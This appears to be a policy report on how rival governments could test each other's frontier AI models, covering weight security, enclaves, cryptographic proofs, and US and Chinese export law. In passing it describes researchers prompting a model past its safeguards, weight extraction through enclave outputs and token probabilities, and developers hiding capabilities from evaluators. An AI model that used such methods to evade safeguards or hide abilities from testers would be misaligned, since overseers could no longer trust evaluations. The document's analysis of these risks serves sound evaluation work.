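With remote access, the developer sets the message cap, keeps the logs and can read the evaluator's probes. An evaluator with its own copy of the weights avoids all three limits. It can run as many prompts as its computers can handle, so the 3 million attempts without a failure needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure would take only computing time. It can train the model on correct answers about biological weapons without showing them to a foreign company. It can also repeat a disputed test years later, even if the developer no longer runs the model.

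Before every test, the evaluator can also confirm that the file hasn't changed by checking its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The developer can't recognise the tester's account and switch to a safer model halfway through. But a hash can't show that the developer handed over the model it intends to sell. The evaluator could check that only after release, by comparing its copy's answers with the public product's.

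An evaluator that receives only the weights can also underestimate the model. Much of a modern model's performance comes from tools and instructions that the developer adds, and the evaluator would have to obtain these or build its own.

Outside evaluators rarely get this kind of access. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) knew of no evaluator that had received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights in order to keep its test questions secret. Some evaluators work directly with the weights for other purposes, but they tend to have close ties to the developer, and some are its employees.

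### Why nobody can take a copy back

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A drive that reads a gigabyte per second could copy it in about 17 minutes. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double the size and the time. Running the model takes more equipment. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the holder would need at least 13 of them just to load the weights, which is well within a government's means.

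The holder would also avoid nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the main public study of how to protect weights from theft, put the cost of running a frontier model at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, or less than $500 for 100 million tokens. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

If the evaluating government returned the drive holding the weights, that would not prove it had kept no copy. Neither a certificate of deletion nor inspections of its data centre would rule out a hidden copy, because a terabyte fits on a drive that could be kept anywhere in the country. If the developer had granted only query access, it could close the account, and the evaluator would keep only the answers it had already received. A copy of the weights loses commercial value as better models appear, so a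 government might eventually tolerate handing over an old model. But the copy would retain any dangerous abilities, and its holder could remove the safeguards by training the model further.

The evaluating government would also have to protect its copy of the weights from everyone else. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among 38 routes by which an attacker could reach a model's weights, and points out that strong defences around the original don't help if such a copy exists. It counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

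### What protection against a state would require

The weights can still be stolen if the developer keeps them, because a rival's testers may work for the same state as the hackers trying to steal them. RAND defined five security levels by the strength of the attacker that a developer could expect to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, encryption where practical |
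| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, secure enclaves when available, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

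A developer that lets in a rival superpower's testers needs SL5, or something close to it. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it interviewed broadly agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. On the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

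*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft standard, describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The current draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

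Current practice may be far from this. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He expects AI models themselves to make weaker attackers more dangerous.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would put the weights on an isolated inner network and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. This would suit a test between rivals particularly well, because the limit works even if nobody notices the theft in progress and doesn't depend on the visitors' honesty. At 10 kilobytes per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than three years to get out. At the same rate, the messages from a full run of the US institute's hacking challenges on o1, 40,000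 of about 4,000 bytes each, would take about four and a half hours to send.

Such a limit could still cause disputes. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers to save outgoing capacity, but evaluators would want to see that reasoning. The calculation suggests that a test of this size could keep it within the limit.

If SL5 is out of reach, a determined rival might be able to steal the weights without any agreement, so refusing a transfer protects them less than it seems to. But stealing them is slow and expensive and may fail, and handing them over would save the rival that effort.

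### Visiting testers and clean rooms

A clean room for weights would be a guarded room with no network connection at the developer's site. Testers would leave their devices outside and work on the developer's machines under escort. They would take away only notes and results the developer had checked. They could examine activations or even change the weights without any of the model leaving the building.

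Parts of a clean room arrangement are routine in other industries. Charnock and colleagues list document review rooms, escorts and personnel screening among the usual safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. But they were writing about document review and company audits, and no one has published a trial of a clean room for a frontier model's weights between rival governments.

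The visitors could learn a lot without taking a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation or pick up from a screen. The developer could reduce this risk by limiting the visitors to a plain terminal and keeping them away from its engineers, but they would then lose access to the people best able to explain a strange result.

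The evaluator would still have to trust the developer, which owns everything in the room. Governments have dealt with a similar trust problem in arms control. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty, which let member states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or could supply its own aircraft. The equivalent for AI testing would be a machine that both sides had inspected, running software that both had approved.

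### A room in a third country

Rivals could also put that machine on neutral ground. A developer would bring its weights on an encrypted drive, and staff from both countries would watch the drive from its arrival to its destruction. This would address the problem that a transfer can't be undone, because the evaluating side would never be alone with the copy. The room could be small, since two servers of a common type, with eight H100s each, could hold the trillion-parameter model in the example, though testers who wanted fast answers would need more.

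The host country would then have police powers over the room. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting secretly, but it warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. It also lists a military takeover among its 38 attack routes. A room inside China would therefore offer an American developer little more protection than a direct transfer, and a Chinese developer could say the same of a room in the United States.

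A small neutral host would have less reason to seize the weights, but it would have to protect them from theft by either rival's intelligence service or anyone else. If both countries deposited a model at the same site, each would have something to lose from a breach, which might encourage restraint, but the site would also be a more attractive target. Singapore is one possible host, since its AI Safety Institute has tested models with the UK and US institutes, but it has not announced a plan to store weights.

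The room would still need computers, and someone has to make their chips.

### How an enclave proves what it runs

Secure enclaves replace the guards and cameras with features built into the processor. Trask and colleagues distinguish two risks from a machine's owner, who could read the data on it, or could run a different program from the one the user asked for and send back false results. An enclave is meant to prevent both.

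The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory so that the owner cannot read it. It creates the encryption key at start-up and destroys it at shutdown. To prove which program is running, the chip produces a signed report, a process called attestation.

1. During manufacture, the chip maker builds secret numbers into the chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The maker also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
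2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates the hash of the next layer before handing over control to it. The resulting list covers everything from the low-level firmware to the test program.
3. The user sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and the list of hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a key for an encrypted connection to that enclave.
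4. The user compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If they all match, it sends its data over the encrypted connection.

The fourth step works only if the user knows what software each hash stands for. The software's authors therefore publish its source code and arrange the build so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file with the same hash. If an operator secretly substituted another version, one honest person could expose it by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

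In a test between two organisations, the developer and the evaluator each check the report, then the developer uploads its secret weights and the evaluator uploads its secret questions. The program runs only after both have approved it. The party that pays for the enclave has no special power except to switch it off.

Both sides may also have code they want to hide. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its program, while the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. The developer can then hide its model's design, and the evaluator can hide its scoring method. In principle, the evaluator could also hide a probe, so the developer couldn't train its next model to avoid setting it off.

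The result has to leave the enclave, and a malicious evaluator could hide pieces of the weights in it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current systems have no defence against an evaluator who smuggles data out by combining individually approved operations. A developer would want to limit the size of the result as well as the list of functions.

### The two published trials

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, the software that handled uploads and approvals in both published trials. The two trials had very different stakes.

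| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a small public model standing in for Anthropic's | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed commercial model |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | Unpublished prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, and a separate set from Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Evaluators | UK AISI | AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, and Singapore's institute |
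| Hardware | An H100 with an AMD processor, on Microsoft's cloud | One H100 with an Intel processor, on Google's cloud |
| What remained exposed | The model's design | None of the weights or prompts, according to the participants |

The 2024 trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a joint calculation at all. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest writing, checking and approving the program. Neither side had a real secret to protect, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges.

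In a 2026 double-blind evaluation, the evaluator kept its questions secret and the developer kept its weights. The prompts came from an MLCommons reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts and later decrypted and judged the answers. In Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind staff wrote that high-stakes testing had previously required either the evaluator to reveal its questions or the developer to hand over its weights.

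The trial showed that a company will load a commercial model into an enclave alongside an outsider's secret questions, though the published accounts of its success come from the organisations that ran it. It also required considerable trust in Google. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the underlying system software either. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and Google also owned the model and the cloud. A rival government probably wouldn't accept Google in all these roles.

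Model size is another limit. If the weights had to fit into one H100's memory at one byte each, the model had at most 80 billion parameters, less than a twelfth as many as the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of linked enclaves, which they have not yet built. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak information about a model. Speed is less of a problem, since enclaves reportedly reduce an H100's performance by less than 5%.

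NIST, the US government agency that houses the country's testing centre, is working with OpenMined on using PySyft for evaluations that protect both the developer's and the data owner's secrets.

### When neither side trusts the other's chips

Someone who puts a secret in an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the machine's owner. Trask and colleagues describe the remaining danger as collusion between the two. A company renting a server can reasonably accept that risk, because the cloud provider and the chip maker would ruin their businesses if customers caught them colluding. Between rival states, however, the owner and the manufacturer may both answer to the government that wants the secret.

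Both trials used processors and AI chips from American companies (Nvidia, and either AMD or Intel). If a Chinese evaluator tested an American model on this equipment, an American intelligence agency that had obtained the signing keys, or had persuaded a manufacturer to weaken the chip, could read the evaluator's questions or forge the result. If American evaluators tested a closed Chinese model on the same equipment, the Chinese developer's weights would be at risk. In both cases, only the Chinese side would have to worry about the manufacturer.

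Using Chinese chips would reverse the problem. Thiergart and colleagues mention a 2024 research design that adds enclave protections to Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, without requiring users to trust the main processor. American developers would presumably refuse to load their weights onto such chips.

Inspectors can check the chips for tampering but may miss it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of AI chips before accepting them and inspecting critical components with X-rays and electrical tests. Two governments could go further by buying a batch on the open market and taking half of it apart. If they bought 26 chips and one had been altered, dismantling 13 at random would give them only a 50% chance of picking it, and they would still have to recognise the alteration. If the flaw were part of the design, every chip would contain it, so inspectors would have no clean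 chip for comparison. The draft standard warns that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

Another option is to use chips from both countries. The two governments could run the same test on an American machine and a Chinese one and compare the answers, which would expose a result that only one side had forged. But this would make secrecy worse, because each machine would hold the weights and the questions, and a single dishonest chip could leak both. For links between buildings, the draft standard requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. That doesn't work for running a model, because a chip has to decrypt the data before it can calculate with it.

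Whoever houses the enclave could also attack it physically. Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers' security claims for current AI chips exclude physical attacks. Researchers have also repeatedly found weaknesses in earlier enclaves, including ways to read secrets from side effects such as timing. An enclave in a rival's data centre would therefore be a poor place for a frontier model's weights. One in a jointly guarded room would be safer, because the guards would prevent physical tampering and the enclave would limit what the guards could see.

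### Proofs that need no trusted chip

An evaluator can check a cryptographic proof of an evaluation result on any computer, so this approach can avoid the chip problem. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a code like a hash that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model on the evaluator's prompt and returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produced that answer and reveals nothing else about them.

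A simpler method from computer science shows how a checker can verify a calculation without repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C, and each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers. The checker can instead choose a random list of numbers, r, multiply B by r and then A by the result, and compare this with C multiplied by r. That takes about 50 million multiplications, some 1,400 times fewer, and a false C will almost never pass.

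In this simple version the checker sees both tables, but in a real test one of them would contain the weights. Hiding the weights requires much more computation from the developer, who has to replace ordinary arithmetic with cryptographic operations. Charnock and colleagues conclude that such methods probably have to become more efficient on large calculations before companies can rely on them at scale.

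Suppose that proving an answer took 1,000 times as much computing as producing it. Proving all 40,000 messages in the o1 cyber run would then take as much computing as producing 40 million. The evaluator could avoid most of this by collecting all the answers first and then asking for proofs of a random sample. If the developer had faked one answer in 20, a sample of 59 would have just under a 5% chance (0.95^59) of missing every fake. Those 59 proofs would take about one and a half times as much computing as the original run. A developer that hid one narrow skill might fake far fewer answers, so the evaluator should also ask for proofs of the failures it finds most suspicious.

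Proofs have two limits that better computing wouldn't remove. The developer has to see the prompts to run them, so the evaluator's questions are no safer than with ordinary query access. Methods exist for calculating with encrypted data, but they add a lot of computation. A commitment, like a hash, also can't show that the committed weights are those of the model due for release. The developer would have to prove after release that the public product used the committed weights, and any update to the model would break the match.

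### Weights that anyone can download

Evaluators don't need this protection for open-weight models. Trask and colleagues call private testing of such models trivial because the evaluator can download the weights and run its tests on its own computers. American evaluators can test many Chinese models this way and keep their questions secret. Chinese evaluators can't do the same with most leading American models, because those are closed.

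## US export controls on model access

An American company that let Chinese government testers use its model would have to consider US export law, even if the weights never left its servers. From 2009 the US government advised that using software on someone else's server was generally not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used either of two models, and withdrew the order 18 days later. As of early December 2026, no published control covered AI models or their weights, but officials had made clear that they could restrict access again.

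### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and a listed item may need a licence for export to some countries but not others. An unlisted item usually needs no licence, even for China, unless BIS restricts the recipient or the intended use.

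Sending an item out of the United States is an export, whether it travels by ship, on a portable drive or over the internet. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a deemed export. Under the definition quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the export is to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company that explains a controlled chip design to a visiting Chinese engineer in California has therefore exported the design to China. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

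A release has to reveal something about the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access isn't one. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although sending object code abroad is still an export.

The regulations don't cover technology or software that its owner has published without restrictions on redistribution. American developers can therefore publish a model's weights online without a licence, and a Chinese evaluator can download them.

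A customer of a hosted model receives only text, not the model's weights, design or source code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code reaches the user. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that companies have relied widely on those opinions.

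### The control on weights, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited exports of advanced chips. The rule also created the first export control on model weights, classified as 4E091, which covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Few if any models had reached that scale by then. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of such models to most countries. The rule exempted published weights and ordinary use of a hosted model.

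The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and removed 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS also removed a companion provision that had extended the control to some weights trained abroad.

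On a plain reading, the removal allows an American company to send a closed model's weights to a civilian Chinese institute without a licence, provided that the institute isn't on a restricted list and the company has no reason to expect military use. In practice, Commerce could stop the transfer with a letter, as it stopped much shallower access in June.

The removal also reopens the question of whether weights are technology or software. Like object code, weights are a file that a computer runs and people can't read. If they were classified as object code, giving them to a foreign national in California would not be a deemed export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says access to the weights is probably a release of technology, and the 2025 rule classified weights as technology.

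### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report, and its order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June.

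Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from an adversary's military intelligence, but did not explain why these models required the restriction.

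The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The order made no exception for allies. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). From 12 June, the institute's British staff would have needed a licence to prompt the model.

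Anthropic argued that the danger was slight because every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. If it is right, the order did not deny Chinese users the abilities described in the Amazon report, since Moonshot, a Chinese company, already offered them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI does that kind of assessment for Commerce, according to S&P Global (2026).

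Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported from the letter. Fable 5 stayed blocked. The government restored access to the version with fewer safeguards first, presumably because it knew who would be using it.

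On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

Between 12 June and the end of the order that cut off foreign users, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

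No such letter to OpenAI has been published. But on 26 June, at the government's informal request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners, which had a similar effect on who could use the model.

### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item that might end up with military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia.

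Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters. Commerce had used them fairly regularly, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). No earlier order had covered every foreigner in the world.

Critics objected that Lutnick applied the military-intelligence provision to all countries, though it concerns only particular ones. The regulations define "technology" as information needed for some other product, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter named no such product. The firm adds that Commerce had previously treated only weights or source code as controllable, not a model as a whole.

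The main objection to controlling query access is that a customer who reads a model's answers hasn't received the model. Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival could copy some of the model's abilities by collecting enough answers, a process called distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, this reply is weak because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as a deemed export, even though skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. That comparison covers only foreigners in the United States, however. For a user in Beijing, Commerce would have to argue that sending a model's answers abroad amounts to sending the model.

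In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the public-notice and interagency process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licences do. This makes access easier to block than to allow, because one department can stop a test with a letter, while a licence for the same test would need reviews by several.

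The critics seem to have the better case on the wording of the rules, but a court may not rule on it for a long time. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court little to decide. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions.

Kessler also warned that BIS could still restrict a model if its developer ignored the voluntary process in Trump's June executive order, S&P Global reported. A developer negotiating with a rival government's evaluators would therefore have to plan for the possibility of another letter, regardless of its view of the legal argument.

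### The November rule and the pending bills

BIS went further with a rule that took effect on 19 November, though it covers chips rather than models. The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips bound for any data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

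Computing used to train or supply models for those companies also counts towards the limit, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Hosting a model for a Chinese customer could therefore count.

The threshold equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 15,800 units. A single evaluation would fall far below it, since the two eight-chip servers that could hold a trillion-parameter model in a jointly guarded room would reach about 2%. However, advanced chips sent to a room in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient has an American parent company.

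The November rule matters mainly as a sign of how BIS reads its powers. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote use, apparently because it assumed it needed a new law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority under the existing law.

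The bill was still a proposal when the rule came out. If Congress passed it, BIS would clearly have the power to control remote use of a controlled item, but the bill would not settle whether an AI model is such an item.

Other bills have similar aims. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and Chinese remote access to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), but Congress had not yet passed that bill. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

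According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so his department is both negotiating with Beijing and tightening limits on Chinese access.

### How the rules would apply to each level

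This table shows how the standing rules would probably treat a foreign tester if Commerce had issued no special order. The last two columns are inferences from the regulations and the commentary on them.

| Access | What the tester receives | Probable treatment | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Text | A service, not an export | An answer could itself contain controlled technology |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Text from a further-trained model | Same as query access | Training a model for a foreign state looks more like helping its military |
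| Internals | Token probabilities, activations or gradients | Perhaps a release of technology | How much the numbers reveal about the model |
| Copy of closed weights | The whole model | An export, or a deemed export inside the United States | Whether weights are technology or object code |
| Published weights | The whole model | Outside the regulations | Little |

Internals access is the hardest level to classify because a release has to reveal the technology, and some kinds of internal data reveal much more than others. A single score from a probe reveals almost nothing about how the model works, but Carlini and colleagues used full token probabilities to recover the final weight matrix of two OpenAI models. A lawyer could reasonably argue that such probabilities reveal technology even if the model's plain answers don't.

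The regulations also have an exception for encrypted data. Sending unclassified software or technology abroad isn't an export if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient and the sender doesn't deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The exception might cover sending an encrypted drive of model weights to Singapore, but not to Beijing. Running the model requires decrypting the weights, however, and it isn't clear that decrypting them inside a secure enclave in Singapore would stay within the exception.

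### A Chinese official querying a model from Beijing

Suppose an official from a civilian Chinese ministry sends prompts from Beijing to an unreleased American model, using a test account that both governments have approved. The American company would be responsible for any export licence, since it is the possible exporter.

Under BIS's older opinions, the company needs no licence because the official receives only answers, but the content of those answers could change that. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an answer might be technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. Giving the official that answer would then be a release, whether or not the model itself counted as transferred.

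A dangerous-capability test is designed to draw out answers that could contain export-controlled information. If a model with reduced safeguards explained how to build controlled equipment for making a biological weapon, the company might have exported the explanation to China. It would not have done so if the answer only repeated published material, but nobody can know before the test what the model will write, so a cautious company would ask for a licence covering the whole evaluation.

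The rules restricting exports to Chinese military intelligence add another risk. Related rules restrict services that Americans provide to it, even when no controlled item is transferred. A company could require the ministry to promise not to share transcripts with the military but couldn't verify that it kept the promise. In June, Commerce found the risk of diversion unacceptable even for ordinary customers of a model with strong safeguards.

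If Commerce had sent a letter like the one in June, the company would certainly need an individual licence. The regulations' exception for some government uses covers cooperating governments and certain international inspectors, but China is not a cooperating government. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick named the organisations that could use one particular model and extended the permission to their foreign staff. A similar letter could name a Chinese testing institute if Washington wanted to allow this.

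### The same official inspecting activations in California

If a Chinese official flies to California and reads a model's activations in a guarded room at the developer's office, US export law still applies, even though the weights stay in the building. Showing the official the activations is a deemed export to China if they reveal technology.

Whether access counts as an export depends largely on what the official sees and keeps. Showing the official a chart on a screen for a few seconds probably isn't a release, given BIS's 2016 explanation, but allowing several days with the activations of every layer might be. If the official took home files containing technology, that would be an ordinary export because the files would physically leave the country.

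Even a release might not need a licence unless the official's employer was on a restricted list or had ties to military intelligence. No entry on the control list covers activations, and 4E091 applied only to weights. The California visit fits the definition of an export better than the Beijing prompts do, but neither clearly needs a licence under the standing rules. Both would have needed one under the June order.

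The visit could break other rules by accident. BIS controls technical information about advanced chips as well as the chips themselves. If an engineer explained the server design while the official waited for a result, the company could be making a deemed export that clearly requires a licence. Keeping the official at a plain terminal, away from the engineers, would therefore reduce both the legal risk and the risk of leaks.

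### When Americans test a Chinese model

Export law also affects American evaluators. If they send a training file with correct answers about making a dangerous pathogen to a Chinese company's server in China, that could be an export of technology unless the material is already public. The regulations have exceptions for US government agencies, but a private contractor working for CAISI would need to make sure that an exception covered it or get a licence.

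Since April 2025, a separate Justice Department rule on personal data has prohibited or restricted many transactions that give China, or companies and people linked to it, bulk access to Americans' sensitive data. Access counts as bulk when it covers more than 100 people's genetic sequences or more than 10,000 people's health records. An evaluator could exceed these thresholds by uploading a single medical test for a model, if the test was built from real patients' records.

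The data rule can also limit what an American developer shows a Chinese evaluator. It would most obviously apply to training data samples that contain records the rule covers. It could even affect query access, since one of the Justice Department's examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the health records it was trained on. The rule exempts the US government's official business, which would probably protect tests that the two governments had formally agreed on. A company that arranged its own tests with a Chinese institute couldn't count on the exemption.

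## Chinese law on data, secrets and technology leaving the country

A Chinese company would probably not need an export licence to let American testers prompt its model through an interface, but it might need one to send them the weights of a leading closed model. This distinction comes from the export controls on large AI models that Beijing proposed in October 2026. Older laws on data, state secrets and espionage also apply. They were not written with foreign government testers in mind, but their terms are broad enough for officials to stop almost any test.

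### From the summer talks to the October draft

In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, described a month of meetings between China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, including some the companies had not yet released. Officials also talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law.

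The sources didn't know whether or when any limits would take effect, and two said they might cover only future models. A group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a more specific scheme in May. Developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced ones. The most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China.

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

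One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. They have to register when they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- license technology from China for use abroad
- come under the ownership or control of a foreign party
- do anything else that MOFCOM tells them to register.

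Registration is less demanding than a licence. The exporter reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. The form also covers exports made without a contract, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A company that lent its weights to foreign testers for free would therefore probably still have to report it. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that imposed registration while the rules were still in draft.

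The requirement has not stopped companies from publishing models. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licences, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Singer and Sheehan argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that the Communist Party loosens its control over technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. The 2026 proposals fit that pattern, since they followed a summer in which Chinese models narrowed the American lead. If the pattern continues, Beijing will become less willing to grant access as its models improve, which is also when Washington will most want to test them.

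### Which models the draft covers

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations, for example on overall performance, usage or safety.

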